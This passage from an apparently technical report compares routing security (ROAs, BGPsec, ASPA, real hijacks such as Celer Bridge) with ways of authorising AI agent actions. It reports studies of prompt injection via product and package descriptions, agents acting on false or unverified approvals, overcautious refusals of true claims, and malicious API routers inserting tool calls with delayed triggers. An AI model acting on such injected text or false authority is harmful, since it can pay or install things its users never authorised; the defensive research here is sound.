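The signature only has to cover the target site and its own start and expiry times, with a recommended lifetime of at most 24 hours. If an agent signs nothing else, anyone who sees the request can reuse the signature on a different request to the same site until it expires. The signature doesn't protect the body of the request unless the agent adds a digest of the body and signs that too. Meunier and Major made the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and computing a digest would force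 agents to hold the whole body in memory before sending it.

If the procurement agent sends its $10,000 request with the minimum signature, a proxy that can read the request could change the amount to $100,000 without invalidating the signature. Signing a digest of the body would prevent this, but the accounts agent would still know only whose key signed the request. Meunier and Major explicitly leave open whether the request is authorised.

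### Payment mandates

Payment mandates come closest to the record in the payment example. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds for purchases by shopping agents, a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Each can be closed, covering one exact purchase, or open, setting limits on purchases the agent may make later.

AP2 is meant for shopping, but the finance director could take the user's place. If the director will not be present when the payment goes out, the procedure is as follows:

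1. The procurement agent drafts an open Payment Mandate, which names the supplier as the only allowed payee, sets a maximum of $10,000 and contains the agent's own public key. It also drafts an open Checkout Mandate for the goods.
2. An interface that contains no language model shows both drafts to the director and obtains a signature. AP2 calls this a trusted surface.
3. The supplier signs the final terms of the sale. The agent then signs closed mandates for that sale. The one for the money contains the exact payee and amount and a hash of the supplier's signed terms.
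4. The provider that holds the company's payment credential checks the signatures and tests the closed Payment Mandate against every limit in the open one. Only then does it release the credential.

If the director is present, the agent skips the open mandates and the director approves the exact purchase. In both cases, the checks must run in deterministic code, even at a company that otherwise uses a language model to handle the payment. AP2 also allows an agent provider on a trusted list to sign in place of the user. The check then relies on that provider having obtained the user's consent.

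The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a shopping protocol that works with AP2. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the signature on the checkout mandate also covers the merchant's signature. A later change to the merchant's terms would therefore invalidate the mandate's signature.

The limits can cover the payee, amount, date and payment method, as well as how often the agent may pay and how much it may pay in total. Small ambiguities in these limits matter. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, so $10,000 is written as 1,000,000, but one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50. Software that read cents as dollars would allow payments a hundred times too large.

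AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every model and agent as a potential attacker, so the limits are meant to contain the damage.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested how much damage remains. They played the role of a dishonest merchant who controlled only the text of product descriptions, and ran AP2's sample code on the small Gemini Flash-Lite models it uses by default. Instructions to fetch another user's payment details succeeded in 90% of trials, and instructions to alter the shopping cart succeeded in 56%. A third kind of description contained a factual claim rather than an instruction, for example that the cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. The agent recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of these trials.

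The researchers had refined the wording against undefended agents, so these rates show what a persistent attacker could achieve. The factual claim worked in at least some trials on all 17 Google models in the study, but in only 1.2% of trials on one model from another company.

The mandates failed to stop the three attacks for different reasons. The agent looks up payment details before any mandate exists, so no mandate can restrict that step. A limit on payees or amounts could have blocked some of the altered carts. The sample agent for unattended purchases sets such limits, but the one for purchases with the user present left its list of limits empty, and AP2's software treats an empty list as satisfied. After the false claim about the discontinued product, the cart matched the merchant's listing and every signature was genuine. The mandate recorded the purchase accurately, but the agent's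 reason for choosing it was mistaken.

Louck and colleagues could block the first two attacks by adding checks on the lookup and the cart. Their only defence against the third was to have the agent ask the user before buying the more expensive of two suitable products. Similarly, a mandate would stop the accounts agent from paying $12,000, but it would not stop the agent from paying the more expensive of two suppliers if somebody had falsely told the procurement agent that the cheaper one had closed.

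### Can software check standing in prose?

A merchant has no standing to declare a competitor's product discontinued, so a check on standing might catch the claim that the mandates missed. *Standing, Not Truth* tests this with software packages. An agent read the registry entries for two packages and had to install one. Each entry combined fixed fields, such as the date of the last release, with a description by the package's publisher. The attacker added one false sentence about the competing package, typically that its development had stopped and the attacker's package had replaced it. The fixed fields favoured the competing package.

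The 72 test cases were built from 24 pairs of packages. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package in all 72, but never when the sentence was absent.

The researchers then rewrote each description as a quotation from its publisher, so that the model could see who was making the claim. The attacker still won all 72. The model repeated the attribution in its replies, then treated the claim as established. With a valid signature on the package, the attacker won 69 of 72, and in half of the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature correctly identified the publisher, but it was not evidence for the publisher's claim about somebody else's package.

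To run the check, a separate model, GLM-5.3, first reads each entry for claims about the competing package. Software then applies the standing rule. If a claim is inadmissible, the software deletes the sentence and the agent chooses again. The attack had succeeded in 131 of 144 trials across Gemini and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the check stopped 130 of those 131 attacks. It changed none of 348 choices between real packages, and it flagged six of 645 pairs in a wider sample of real packages and shop products.

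An attacker who knew how the check worked found wording that passed it, but the wording was so vague that it changed only 6 of 348 choices. Results were weaker on other models. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 426 of 840 trials across 13 further models, ranging from none of 24 with GPT-5.5 to 63 of 72 with Mistral Nemo. Deleting the false sentence left 44 successes. Louck and colleagues had predicted that the attack would still succeed on at most one of the 13 models after the deletion, but it did on seven. The false sentence may not explain all 44 successes, since models still picked the attacker's package in 28 of the 426 cases when the whole description was removed.

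Louck and colleagues identify two kinds of attack that the rule cannot stop:

- **False claims about oneself.** The rule admits anything a publisher says about its own package. The one attack that survived the main test had a second sentence of this kind.
- **False rules for choosing.** An attacker can tell the agent which qualities matter, for example that a good package must have a feature that only the attacker's has. Such a rule makes no claim about any of the packages on offer, so there is no subject to check.

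The first limitation is serious for agents that look for other agents. If a translation agent exaggerates its skill on its agent card, it is making a claim about itself, so the standing rule would allow the exaggeration.

The check can also delete a true and useful statement, such as a maintainer's warning that another package contains a security flaw, because the warning is a claim about somebody else. A registry would have to add recognised security teams to AUTHORITY(*p*) for such warnings, or agents would never see them.

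Applying the standing rule is as mechanical as ROV, but a model first has to extract the claim and its subject from prose. When Louck and colleagues ran two models over the same 600 pairs of real entries, one flagged six and the other four, and they agreed on only two. At first, the model that located the sentence for deletion also started carrying out the agent's task of choosing a package, which appeared in the registry text it was supposed to examine. It stopped doing this once the researchers separated the task from the text.

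### Checking the proof at the payment tool

A payment tool can avoid most of this difficulty by accepting only fixed fields. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests such a tool gate, which is ordinary software that checks credentials before an agent's action takes effect. In the paper's example, an agent receives a message saying that a $100 expense claim has been approved, but nobody has approved it.

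The gate accepts a proof π for an action *x* under this rule:

Verify(π) = Bind(π) and Fresh(π) and, for some group *Q* in 𝒬ₓ, *Q* ⊆ *S*(π)

Bind means the signatures cover this particular action, including its object and scope. Fresh means the signatures are recent enough. *S*(π) is the set of people or services whose signatures the proof contains, and 𝒬ₓ is the list of groups whose joint approval is enough.

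Suppose the company requires any two of the finance director, the controller and the chief executive to approve the $10,000 payment. The list 𝒬ₓ then contains three pairs. A proof signed by the finance director and the controller passes, but it fails if the payment is $12,000, because the signatures do not cover that amount, or if the proof has expired. Two signatures from the finance director also fail, because the gate counts each signer once.

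Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the size of the smallest sufficient group:

κ(*x*) = min |*Q*| over all *Q* in 𝒬ₓ

To produce a valid proof of a false claim, an attacker must compromise one signer if a single signature is enough and two under a two-of-three rule. This assumes that the signers keep their keys separately. If the director's and the controller's keys sit on the same server, an attacker who breaks into that server has both.

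In one experiment, researchers gave four models 240 false claims each, all with invalid proofs, and recorded how often the models asked the tool to act and how often it did.

| Model | Model requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, since the gate rejects every invalid proof. The main finding, in the middle column, is that two of the models would have acted on an invalid proof more than half the time if the tool had relied on their judgement. The gate protects against this only if the agent has no other way to make the payment.

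Checking a proof does not protect an agent against a false claim whose proof is valid. In a separate test, Llama 4 Maverick received false claims signed by compromised signers. Every action went through once the number of these signers reached the authority threshold, and none did below it. A thief who controls the director's key can therefore use a valid approval to pass a check that requires only one signature.

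A stricter rule may also make agents less likely to act on true claims. When the researchers required two of three signatures, Claude Sonnet 5 acted on only 0.8% of the true claims. The gate only blocks requests, so it cannot make an overcautious model send one.

### Should the model see the credential?

A developer can show a signed approval to the model and let it decide, or have software check the approval where the model can't influence the result. Routing leaves little room for this choice, because the software that learns a route's status also applies the operator's policy. However, an Invalid route that a router keeps at a low preference can still divert traffic, and labelling a claim but leaving it where a model can read it carries a similar risk.

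Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of such labels by giving three models the same claims with different information about their source. The table shows how often each model requested the protected action when the claim was false.

| Information with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Wording that asserts authority | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
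| A verified identity | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Outdated or out-of-scope provenance | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Metadata unrelated to authority | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

The models had no way to distinguish true claims from false ones, and their rates for true claims were within seven percentage points of these. The labels therefore changed how often a model acted without helping it make that distinction. A verified identity made Nemotron stop acting, while irrelevant metadata made it act more often. Claude never acted and Llama nearly always did, so the test revealed little about either model beyond Llama's response to outdated provenance.

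An earlier experiment by the same group found the opposite effect. Claude and Nemotron requested the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when a false claim came with both a verified identity and delegated authority, and the increases were similar for true claims. The added authority may explain why the results differ, but the experiments also used different tasks. In TrustFork, proving that the subagents' labels were genuine also slightly increased the harm.

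Some evidence favours showing credentials. When somebody had reused an old proof, the models could see the dates, and their requests fell by 73.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude, 33.3 for Nemotron and 3.3 for Llama. Warnings also helped in the package experiments. A line saying that nobody had verified the descriptions or checked their claims about other packages cut the attacker's wins from 72 of 72 to 51. An annotation around the false sentence, which named its speaker and told the model not to base its choice on that sentence, cut them to three.

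Those three failures show that a label can backfire: the annotation was worded as if it came from the registry, and the model took it for an official warning about the honest package. Deleting the sentence left the attacker with no wins and did not depend on how the model interpreted a warning.

For the $10,000 payment, the evidence clearly favours a check outside the model. Software can compare the payee, amount, date and signers, and the models' responses to credentials vary too much to replace that comparison. If the tool refuses a payment, the accounts agent should still learn why, so that it can ask for the missing approval. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the models took a safe next step after each of 257 refusals, but they had also just received the true approval record, which made the right choice much easier.

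A2A lets an agent that needs an approval pause its task and mark it as awaiting authorisation. Ghumare points out that this status does not itself grant authorisation, and that an approval for one pause does not extend to later messages in the same task. The accounts agent would therefore need a new approval if the supplier sent a second invoice.

When the company has approved two suppliers equally, a gate has no basis for checking the model's choice between them. If a false claim about one supplier decides the choice, the payment can still have the right signatures, payee and amount. The signed limit caps the loss at $10,000, but whether the loss happens depends on how the model weighs what it has read.

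## Why can a route with a valid origin still be false?

An ordinary route announcement carries no signature, unlike the signed approval that a payment tool can require. An attacker can therefore write any AS number at the end of the path, including the one that a ROA authorises.

### Forging the origin

Suppose AS64500 announces only 10.20.0.0/16, but its operator has published a ROA with a maximum length of 24 in case it needs smaller blocks later. AS64511 announces 10.20.30.0/24 with the path "64511 64500", as if AS64500 had originated that block and passed it on. A router checking this route against the ROA marks it Valid because the prefix lies inside 10.20.0.0/16, its length does not exceed 24, and the path ends in AS64500, the authorised origin.

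AS64500 does not announce the /24, so the false route is the only one for that prefix. Longest match therefore sends the traffic to AS64511, even though the forgery makes the path one network longer. For this reason, *The Use of maxLength in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (Gilad, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) treats this forged-origin hijack as just as damaging as an ordinary hijack of a smaller block. The ROA in the example permits 511 prefixes and AS64500 announces one of them, so an attacker could use the other 510.

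With a maximum length of 16, the false /24 would be Invalid whatever AS number came last in its path. Gilad and colleagues recommend a "minimal ROA", which lists only the prefixes the network actually announces. AS64511 could still announce the whole /16 with a forged origin, and that route would be Valid. But it would compete with the genuine route, usually at a disadvantage because of its longer path, so it would attract only part of the traffic.

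Loose ROAs used to be common. In June 2017, 12% of the prefixes in ROAs had a maximum length greater than their own length, and 84% of those covered smaller blocks that the holder did not announce.

Some holders have a good reason to authorise a block that nobody normally announces. AS64500's operator might hire a company to filter out floods of malicious traffic. During a flood, the company announces 10.20.0.0/22, draws in the traffic, removes the malicious part and returns the rest. New ROAs take effect too slowly for an emergency, so the operator has to sign one for the company's AS in advance. Between floods nobody announces the /22, and an attacker who forges the company's AS number as the origin would again have the only route to it.

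### Celer Bridge, 2022

On 17 August 2022 an attacker used a loose ROA to rob users of Celer Bridge, a service for converting between cryptocurrencies. Part of the service ran on Amazon's servers, at addresses in 44.235.216.0/24. Amazon's ROAs allowed three of its AS numbers to originate parts of the surrounding space in blocks of any size from a /10 down to a /24, according to Madory, in *What can be learned from recent BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?*

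The attacker first had to get past the filters that providers build from routing registries. *Yet another BGP hijacking towards AS16509* (Miao, 2022) includes log entries showing two additions to AltDB, a free registry. One added an Amazon AS number to the list of networks whose routes QuickHostUK, a small British hosting company, could pass on. The other recorded the /24 as an Amazon route. QuickHostUK may itself have been a victim.

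At 19:39 UTC the /24 appeared with QuickHostUK's number in the path and an Amazon number at the end. Arelion, QuickHostUK's large upstream carrier, rejects Invalid routes, but this one was Valid, and it quickly spread around the world. The attacker could then impersonate part of Celer Bridge and served visitors malicious contracts that sent their assets to the attacker's wallet. Coinbase's *Celer Bridge incident analysis* reports 32 victims and losses of $235,000.

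The attacker withdrew and restored the route several times before dropping it for good at 22:07. Amazon started announcing the same /24 an hour later.

According to Madory, a tighter ROA from Amazon would have made the false /24 Invalid, and Arelion would have rejected it. That ROA would have authorised only 44.224.0.0/11, from one AS number and with a maximum length of 11. The attacker could instead have forged the origin of the whole /11, but that route would have had to compete with Amazon's own route everywhere.

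### Forged paths in Chinese address space, 2026

Two networks, AS402425 and AS198474, diverted Chinese carriers' addresses between June and October 2026 and changed their method halfway through. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) reconstructs the campaign from public routing archives.

From 10 June to 7 July, the two networks announced thirteen /24 blocks inside the address space of China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, with their own AS numbers as the origin. The median announcement lasted 5.5 minutes. None of the blocks had a ROA, so the false routes were NotFound and networks that checked origins had no grounds to reject them. By November, ROAs covered 12 of the 13 blocks, and the same announcements for those 12 would have been Invalid.

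On 19 July a different kind of route appeared, with the path "852 41095 402425 4837". The last number belongs to China Unicom, which is entitled to originate its own addresses, and 41095 belongs to a carrier called IPTP. The link between China Unicom and AS402425 was false. AS64511's forgery of the whole /16 took the same form. Origin validation gives such a route the same result as China Unicom's own route.

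The scale also grew, from 3,328 addresses across the 13 blocks in the first phase to about 1.44 million across the six China Unicom blocks on 19 July. On 1 August, a single snapshot contained 1,294 China Mobile prefixes with AS402425 in the path. That number later settled at 225 and then fell to 76, and the last of these routes disappeared after 14 October.

BGPKIT's analyst at first missed the whole second phase. The initial search looked for announcements with either network as the origin, so the campaign appeared to have ended on 7 July. A second search, for either network's number anywhere in the path, found the later activity. BGPKIT says this activity lasted four months, but the dates it gives, 19 July to 14 October, span a little under three. The second-phase counts are minimums because they come from one snapshot a day at one collection point. Routing archives record routes, not packets,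 so they do not show how much traffic AS402425 received or what it did with it.

### BGPsec: a signature for every hop

The most direct remedy is to have every network sign what it passes on. BGPsec, an extension of BGP, works as follows when AS64500's route travels through AS64501 to AS64502:

1. AS64500 signs the prefix, its own number and the number of the network it is sending the route to, AS64501.
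2. AS64501 checks that signature. It then adds its own number and signs the result, including AS64500's signature and the number of the next recipient, AS64502.
3. AS64502 checks both signatures with public keys certified in the RPKI.

AS64511 cannot produce the path "64511 64500" under this scheme, because it would need a signature from AS64500 that names AS64511 as the recipient. Copying the signature AS64500 gave to AS64501 would not help, because that signature names AS64501. For the same reason, AS402425 could not have inserted itself above China Unicom.

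A route leak passes all of these checks. The routes that MainOne sent to China Telecom really had come from MainOne's peers, so all three could have signed truthfully.

The greater difficulty is adoption. If a single network on the path does not use BGPsec, the protection is lost, because that network passes on an ordinary unsigned route. Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, who surveyed routing security in 2026, describe BGPsec as "essentially undeployed". Modern routers can handle computing the signatures, so they no longer regard that as the main obstacle. Managing the records and certificates is now the larger burden, especially for small networks.

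### Why partial adoption gains so little

A network that adopts BGPsec early can only prefer signed routes, because refusing unsigned ones would cut it off from most of the internet. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) examines how much protection this preference adds beyond origin validation.

They simulated attacks on a map of 39,056 networks from September 2012, which recorded who paid whom. In each attack, one network falsely claimed a direct link to another, like AS64511 forging the origin of the /16, and announced the path over ordinary BGP. Their measure of security was the average share of other networks that kept a genuine route:

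*H*(*S*) = average, over all attackers *m* and targets *d*, of (networks that still route to *d*) / (|*V*| − 2)

*S* is the set of networks that use BGPsec, and |*V*| is the number of networks on the map. Subtracting 2 excludes the attacker and the target.

When no network used BGPsec and origin validation worked everywhere, *H* was at least 60%, because the attacker's path was always one network longer than the target's own announcement and most networks therefore preferred the genuine route. BGPsec could raise *H* by at most 40 percentage points.

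How much BGPsec could gain depended on how each network ranked security against money and path length. Routers normally prefer routes through paying customers, then peers, then providers, and compare path lengths only after that. For each possible rank of security, Lychev and colleagues found the networks that would choose the false route no matter who had adopted BGPsec, which set an upper limit on *H*. They compared these limits with a survey of 100 network operators, 29 of whom did not say how they would rank security.

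| Rank of security | Operators who would choose it | Upper limit on *H* | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | About 100% | About 40 points |
| Second, after money | 20% | 89% | 29 points |
| Third, after money and path length | 41% | 75% | 15 points |

The most popular policy therefore gained the least. These limits are also optimistic, because reaching them could require every network to adopt BGPsec. In a more realistic test, about half of all networks adopted it, including the largest carriers. The average gain was about 24 points when networks put security first, and much smaller under the other two policies.

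The main reason is what Lychev and colleagues call a protocol downgrade attack, in which a network drops a signed route for a false unsigned one. In one of their examples, a web-hosting company buys a direct connection from Level 3, a very large carrier, and has a signed route to it. An attacker falsely claims to be connected to Level 3, and the false route reaches the company through a peer. The false path is four hops long, but the company's router switches to it because sending traffic through a peer costs nothing. The company cannot tell that the route is false because it looks like any other unsigned route.

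BGPsec could make some networks less safe. In another example, a Polish provider's upstream carrier adopted BGPsec and switched from a short unsigned route to a longer signed one. This lengthened the genuine route that the Polish provider received, so the provider chose a shorter false one. BGPsec caused such harm less often than it helped, and the harm could not occur when networks ranked security third among their criteria for choosing routes.

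The study left out hijacks of smaller blocks because it assumed that origin validation would stop them, so its 60% baseline does not apply to a case like Celer Bridge. In that case, even a router that ranked signed routes first would follow the attacker's /24 unless it rejected all unsigned routes.

### ASPA: a published list of providers

Like a ROA, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) keeps the evidence outside the announcement. Each network publishes a signed list of its providers in the RPKI, and other networks use these lists to check whether a path is plausible.

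The test relies on the commercial rules that a route leak breaks. A normal path goes up from the origin to its provider, and perhaps to that provider's provider. It may then cross one link between peers before going down from provider to customer. If a route goes down and then up again, it has passed through a customer that should not have forwarded it.

Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2026), in *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects*, specify the procedure. For a path of *N* networks, the router:

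1. starts at the origin and counts networks upwards until it reaches one with a record that does not list the next network as a provider. The count, including that network, is *U*.
2. starts at the neighbour that sent the route and counts in the same way towards the origin. This count is *D*. If the neighbour is a customer or peer, the path should only have climbed, so the router sets *D* to 0.
3. marks the path **Invalid** if *U* + *D* < *N*.
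4. otherwise repeats both counts, this time also stopping at any network without a record. If the new total is less than *N*, the path is **Unknown**. If not, it is **Valid**.

Suppose AS64500's record lists AS64501 as its only provider, and AS64511 sends the path "64511 64500" to its own provider. AS64511 is not on the list, so the count stops at the origin and *U* is 1. *D* is 0 because the provider received the route from a customer. The total is less than 2, so the path is Invalid even if a loose ROA makes the origin Valid.

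In the Celer Bridge hijack, Arelion could have used this check to reject the route from QuickHostUK if Amazon had published its providers. Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* reaches the same conclusion about the 2026 hijack that delivered malicious Virtualizor updates.

ASPA needs far fewer participants than BGPsec. If AS64500 has published a record, a network that receives the forged route from a customer or peer can detect the forgery by checking that record, even if no other network on the path takes part. Leaks can be caught the same way. In the MainOne case, China Telecom received a content network's route through MainOne, which was the content network's peer and would not have been on its list of providers. If the content network had published that list, China Telecom could have detected the leak by checking it.

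An attacker can try to avoid the check by forging a longer path. AS64511 might announce "64511 64501 64500", in which the link between AS64500 and its provider AS64501 is genuine but the link between AS64501 and AS64511 is false. If AS64501 has published its own providers, the path is Invalid. If it has no record, the path is Unknown, and Azimov and colleagues recommend treating Unknown paths like Valid ones. Each extra network makes a forged route to the /16 less attractive, but the added length is no disadvantage to the attacker if a loose ROA permits the /24. Tight ROAs therefore remain useful alongside ASPA.

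The forged path cannot go any higher than a network at the top of the hierarchy that has published a record. Such a network has no providers, which it can declare by listing only the reserved number AS 0. Any path that shows it as another network's customer is then false. Zhang (2026), in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, found such declarations from several of the largest carriers, including Cogent and Arelion, among the 4,139 ASPA records published by 16 November 2026.

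ASPA offers much less protection against a network's own provider. If AS64511 sends "64511 64500" to one of its customers, *U* and *D* are both at least 1, so their sum is at least 2 and the path is Valid. The false link looks like an ordinary connection between peers at the top of the path. Azimov and colleagues consider such attacks unrealistic, because a provider has a contract with its customers, who could sue or leave. Engineers at a July meeting of the internet's main standards body, the IETF (2026), nevertheless discussed closing this gap by letting networks register their customers and peers too. One participant worried about the size of the resulting databases.

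ASPA is still a draft. By August 2026 the working group had agreed on the text but had not yet sent it for the final approval that would make it a proposed standard. In mid-November Zhang quoted version 29. Adoption has already begun, as networks have been able to publish ASPA records through the regional registries since December 2025.

### RFC 9234: a marker against leaks

As Cloudflare's *BGP Role model* points out, each network used to have to enforce the rules against leaks by itself. RFC 9234, a standard from 2022, builds them into BGP:

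1. When two routers connect, each states its network's role, such as customer, provider or peer. If the roles do not fit together, the routers refuse the connection.
2. A network that sends a route to a customer or peer adds a marker called Only to Customer, which contains its own AS number. If the sender leaves the marker out, the recipient adds it.
3. A network may pass a marked route only to its customers.
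4. A network rejects a marked route that arrives from a customer. It also rejects one from a peer, unless the marker contains that peer's own number.

If MainOne's routers had followed this standard, they would not have sent the peers' routes to China Telecom, despite the configuration error. If the peers and China Telecom had followed it but MainOne had not, the marker would normally still have reached China Telecom, because routers pass on optional information of this kind even when they do not recognize it. China Telecom would then have rejected the route because it came from a customer and carried the marker.

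The marker is unsigned, so a network that leaks routes on purpose can delete it. It still complements ASPA, which can reject a leak that has already happened but cannot stop a network from starting one. Both could greatly limit leaks without universal adoption. Servillo and colleagues cite estimates that ASPA at well-placed networks could cut the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96%. Markers based on RFC 9234 could suppress more than 98% of multi-hop leaks if enough of the best-connected carriers used them.

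### Which remedy stops which false route?

The table shows each check applied to three routes. In the first two, AS64511 claims a link that does not exist. In the third, AS64501 passes a route from its peer AS64500 to its provider, AS64502.

| Check | Forged origin: "64511 64500" | Invented hop higher up: "64511 64501 64500" | Leak: "64501 64500" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin validation | Only if the prefix is longer than the ROA allows | Only if the prefix is longer than the ROA allows | No |
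| BGPsec | Yes, if the receiving network refuses unsigned routes | Yes, if the receiving network refuses unsigned routes | No |
| ASPA, on a route from a customer or peer | Yes, if AS64500 has listed its providers | Yes, if AS64501 has listed its providers | Yes, if AS64500 has listed its providers |
| RFC 9234 | No | No | Yes, unless a network deletes the marker |

Even a route that passes all four checks may not describe where packets go. AS64501 could announce a genuine, correctly signed path through AS64500 and then forward the traffic somewhere else. BGPsec and ASPA check only announcements. Servillo and colleagues think the hardest open technical problem in routing security is checking those announcements against how routers actually forward traffic.

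## What happens when instructions pass through intermediaries?

A network that relays a route can forge part of the path, as AS64511 does, or leak a genuine route to a network that should not have it, as MainOne did. Similarly, a service between an AI agent and its model can alter a message, and an agent can pass on a genuine approval without the limits that came with it.

### Services between an agent and its model

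Many agents reach their model through an API router, a service that offers several providers' models at one address. (API routers are unrelated to the routers that run BGP.) People use them to save money or to reach models that are unavailable in their region. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 popular applications that could use such a service, and 23 let the user set one up.

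TLS encrypts a connection between two endpoints, and here the API router is one of them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router decrypts the agent's request, chooses an account with a provider, and sends the request on over a second encrypted connection. The response comes back the same way. Without breaking any encryption, the router can therefore read and change everything, including tool calls, the structured parts of a response that specify what the agent's software should run. The agent cannot tell whether the response it receives is the one the provider sent.

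*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) tested 28 paid API routers and 400 free ones. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen routers accessed Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet.

Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes two API routers that used triggers that made them harder to catch. One altered instructions only after 50 requests, and the other targeted sessions in which commands ran without the user's approval. A short test could have missed both. A request may also pass through several routers, and the user normally sees only the first, so a legitimate router can forward requests to a malicious one without the user knowing.

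In a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 services that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses. This does not show that tampering has stopped. If 2.1% of services tampered, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, a random group of 20 would include no tampering services about 65% of the time. The tests also used separate, harmless requests, which might not have set off a delayed trigger.

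Wu and colleagues did find other discrepancies. Four services returned tool calls that the request had disabled, but none did so when retested 11 to 18 days later. Five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. They may have added hidden text to the request or only counted tokens differently.

### What coding agents did with altered responses

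In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents would notice tampering. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, which ran hostile code, added bugs, leaked private data or installed compromised packages. They inserted each call into recordings of three real programming tasks, for 1,200 runs per setting.

| Protection | Agents tested | Malicious calls blocked |
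|---|---|---|
| The agent's own permission settings | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, OpenCode | 0% |
| A list of approved domains and packages | Claude Code | 31–44% |
| Review by another model | Claude Code | 39–64% |

The more cautious settings did not help. Claude Code's planning mode told the model not to change anything, but the agent's software still ran a call that the model had never made. Some products had a model review each action, but the review requests passed through the same API router. The reviewers in the last row were contacted directly but still missed many of the calls. Of the calls that the two added protections blocked, between 9% and 53% were harmless.

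A user might not notice the attack, because the agent often still finishes the task. Across four models, tampering reduced the share of tasks completed by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. Luo and colleagues made the tampering harder to see by making the code less secure without changing what it visibly did. In a set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness. The best content filter caught 30% of the altered exercises. Such filters look for suspicious code, but the altered code looked like ordinary code the model could have written.

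### Signing the response at its source

Luo and colleagues propose that the provider sign the parts of a response that determine what the agent does. Their system, sign-c, works as follows:

1. Software at the provider takes the tool calls, in order, and the model's reason for stopping. It converts them to a standard form so that harmless reformatting will not matter.
2. It signs the record *b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(*κ*(*q*)), *H*(*κ*(*c*))⟩. Here *s* is the session, *t* is the turn, *q* is the request, and *c* is the selected part of the response. The function *κ* converts each to the standard form, and *H* computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the input does.
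3. The API router forwards the response and the signature.
4. Software beside the agent computes the same record from the request it sent and the response it received. If the records differ, or the signature is missing or invalid, it discards the response before the agent can act.

The record includes the request, so the check also fails if the API router changed the user's question. It also includes the session and turn, which prevent the router from reusing an old response.

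Only the provider and the user need to take part in sign-c, whereas BGPsec needs every network on the path. The user's software already has the provider's key and is set to require signed responses from the provider, so the API router cannot bypass the check by removing the signature. The software must get the key and this requirement by a path that the API router does not control, such as a direct connection to the provider.

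The API router can still refuse to forward a response. It can also change the accompanying prose or the reported usage, because the signature covers neither. If the accounts agent acts on the prose, a false summary of an invoice could mislead it even when every tool call is authentic.

The check added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the median time the model took to respond. It stopped every altered response in the tests and rejected none of the 694 unaltered ones. Those tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not responses that arrive in pieces. The main obstacle is that providers have to sign their responses, and Liu and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no provider enforced this kind of protection.

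Xie and colleagues propose an alternative that works without the provider's help. The API router's operator handles messages inside an enclave, an isolated part of a processor that even the operator cannot read or change. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the code running there, and the user's software checks it before sending anything. This adds about six milliseconds per request. The fingerprint shows only which code is running, so someone still has to check that the code is safe.

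### Receipts for permitted changes

Some intermediaries have good reasons to change a message. A company's gateway might remove personal data from a response, which would invalidate a signature over the original. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a chain of signed receipts for such changes:

1. The provider signs a hash of its original response.
2. Each intermediary that changes the response signs a receipt containing the hash before the change and the hash after it.
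3. The last service signs a hash of the response it delivers and attaches the receipts.
4. The user's software checks the signatures and confirms that the hashes form an unbroken chain from the provider's response to the one that arrived.

A similar chain can cover changes to the request. An unrecorded change breaks the chain. The user decides which signers to trust. In tests on a local simulator, checking the receipts took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the type of response. Guan notes that a receipt does not prove that the change was correct or reasonable.

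### An approval that three agents restate

Suppose the finance director approves the $10,000 payment, provided the goods have arrived. The approval then passes through three agents, and each one restates it.

| Writer | Message | What the writer left out |
|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Pay the supplier up to $10,000 for the March order once the warehouse confirms delivery. | – |
| Orchestrator | The director has approved up to $10,000 for the supplier's March order, after delivery. | Who must confirm delivery |
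| Procurement agent | The supplier's $10,000 for March is approved. | The delivery condition, and that $10,000 was a maximum |
| Accounts agent | Pay the supplier $10,000. Approved by the finance director. | Which order the payment is for |

None of the agents invented the approval, but the company may now pay $10,000 for goods that never arrived.

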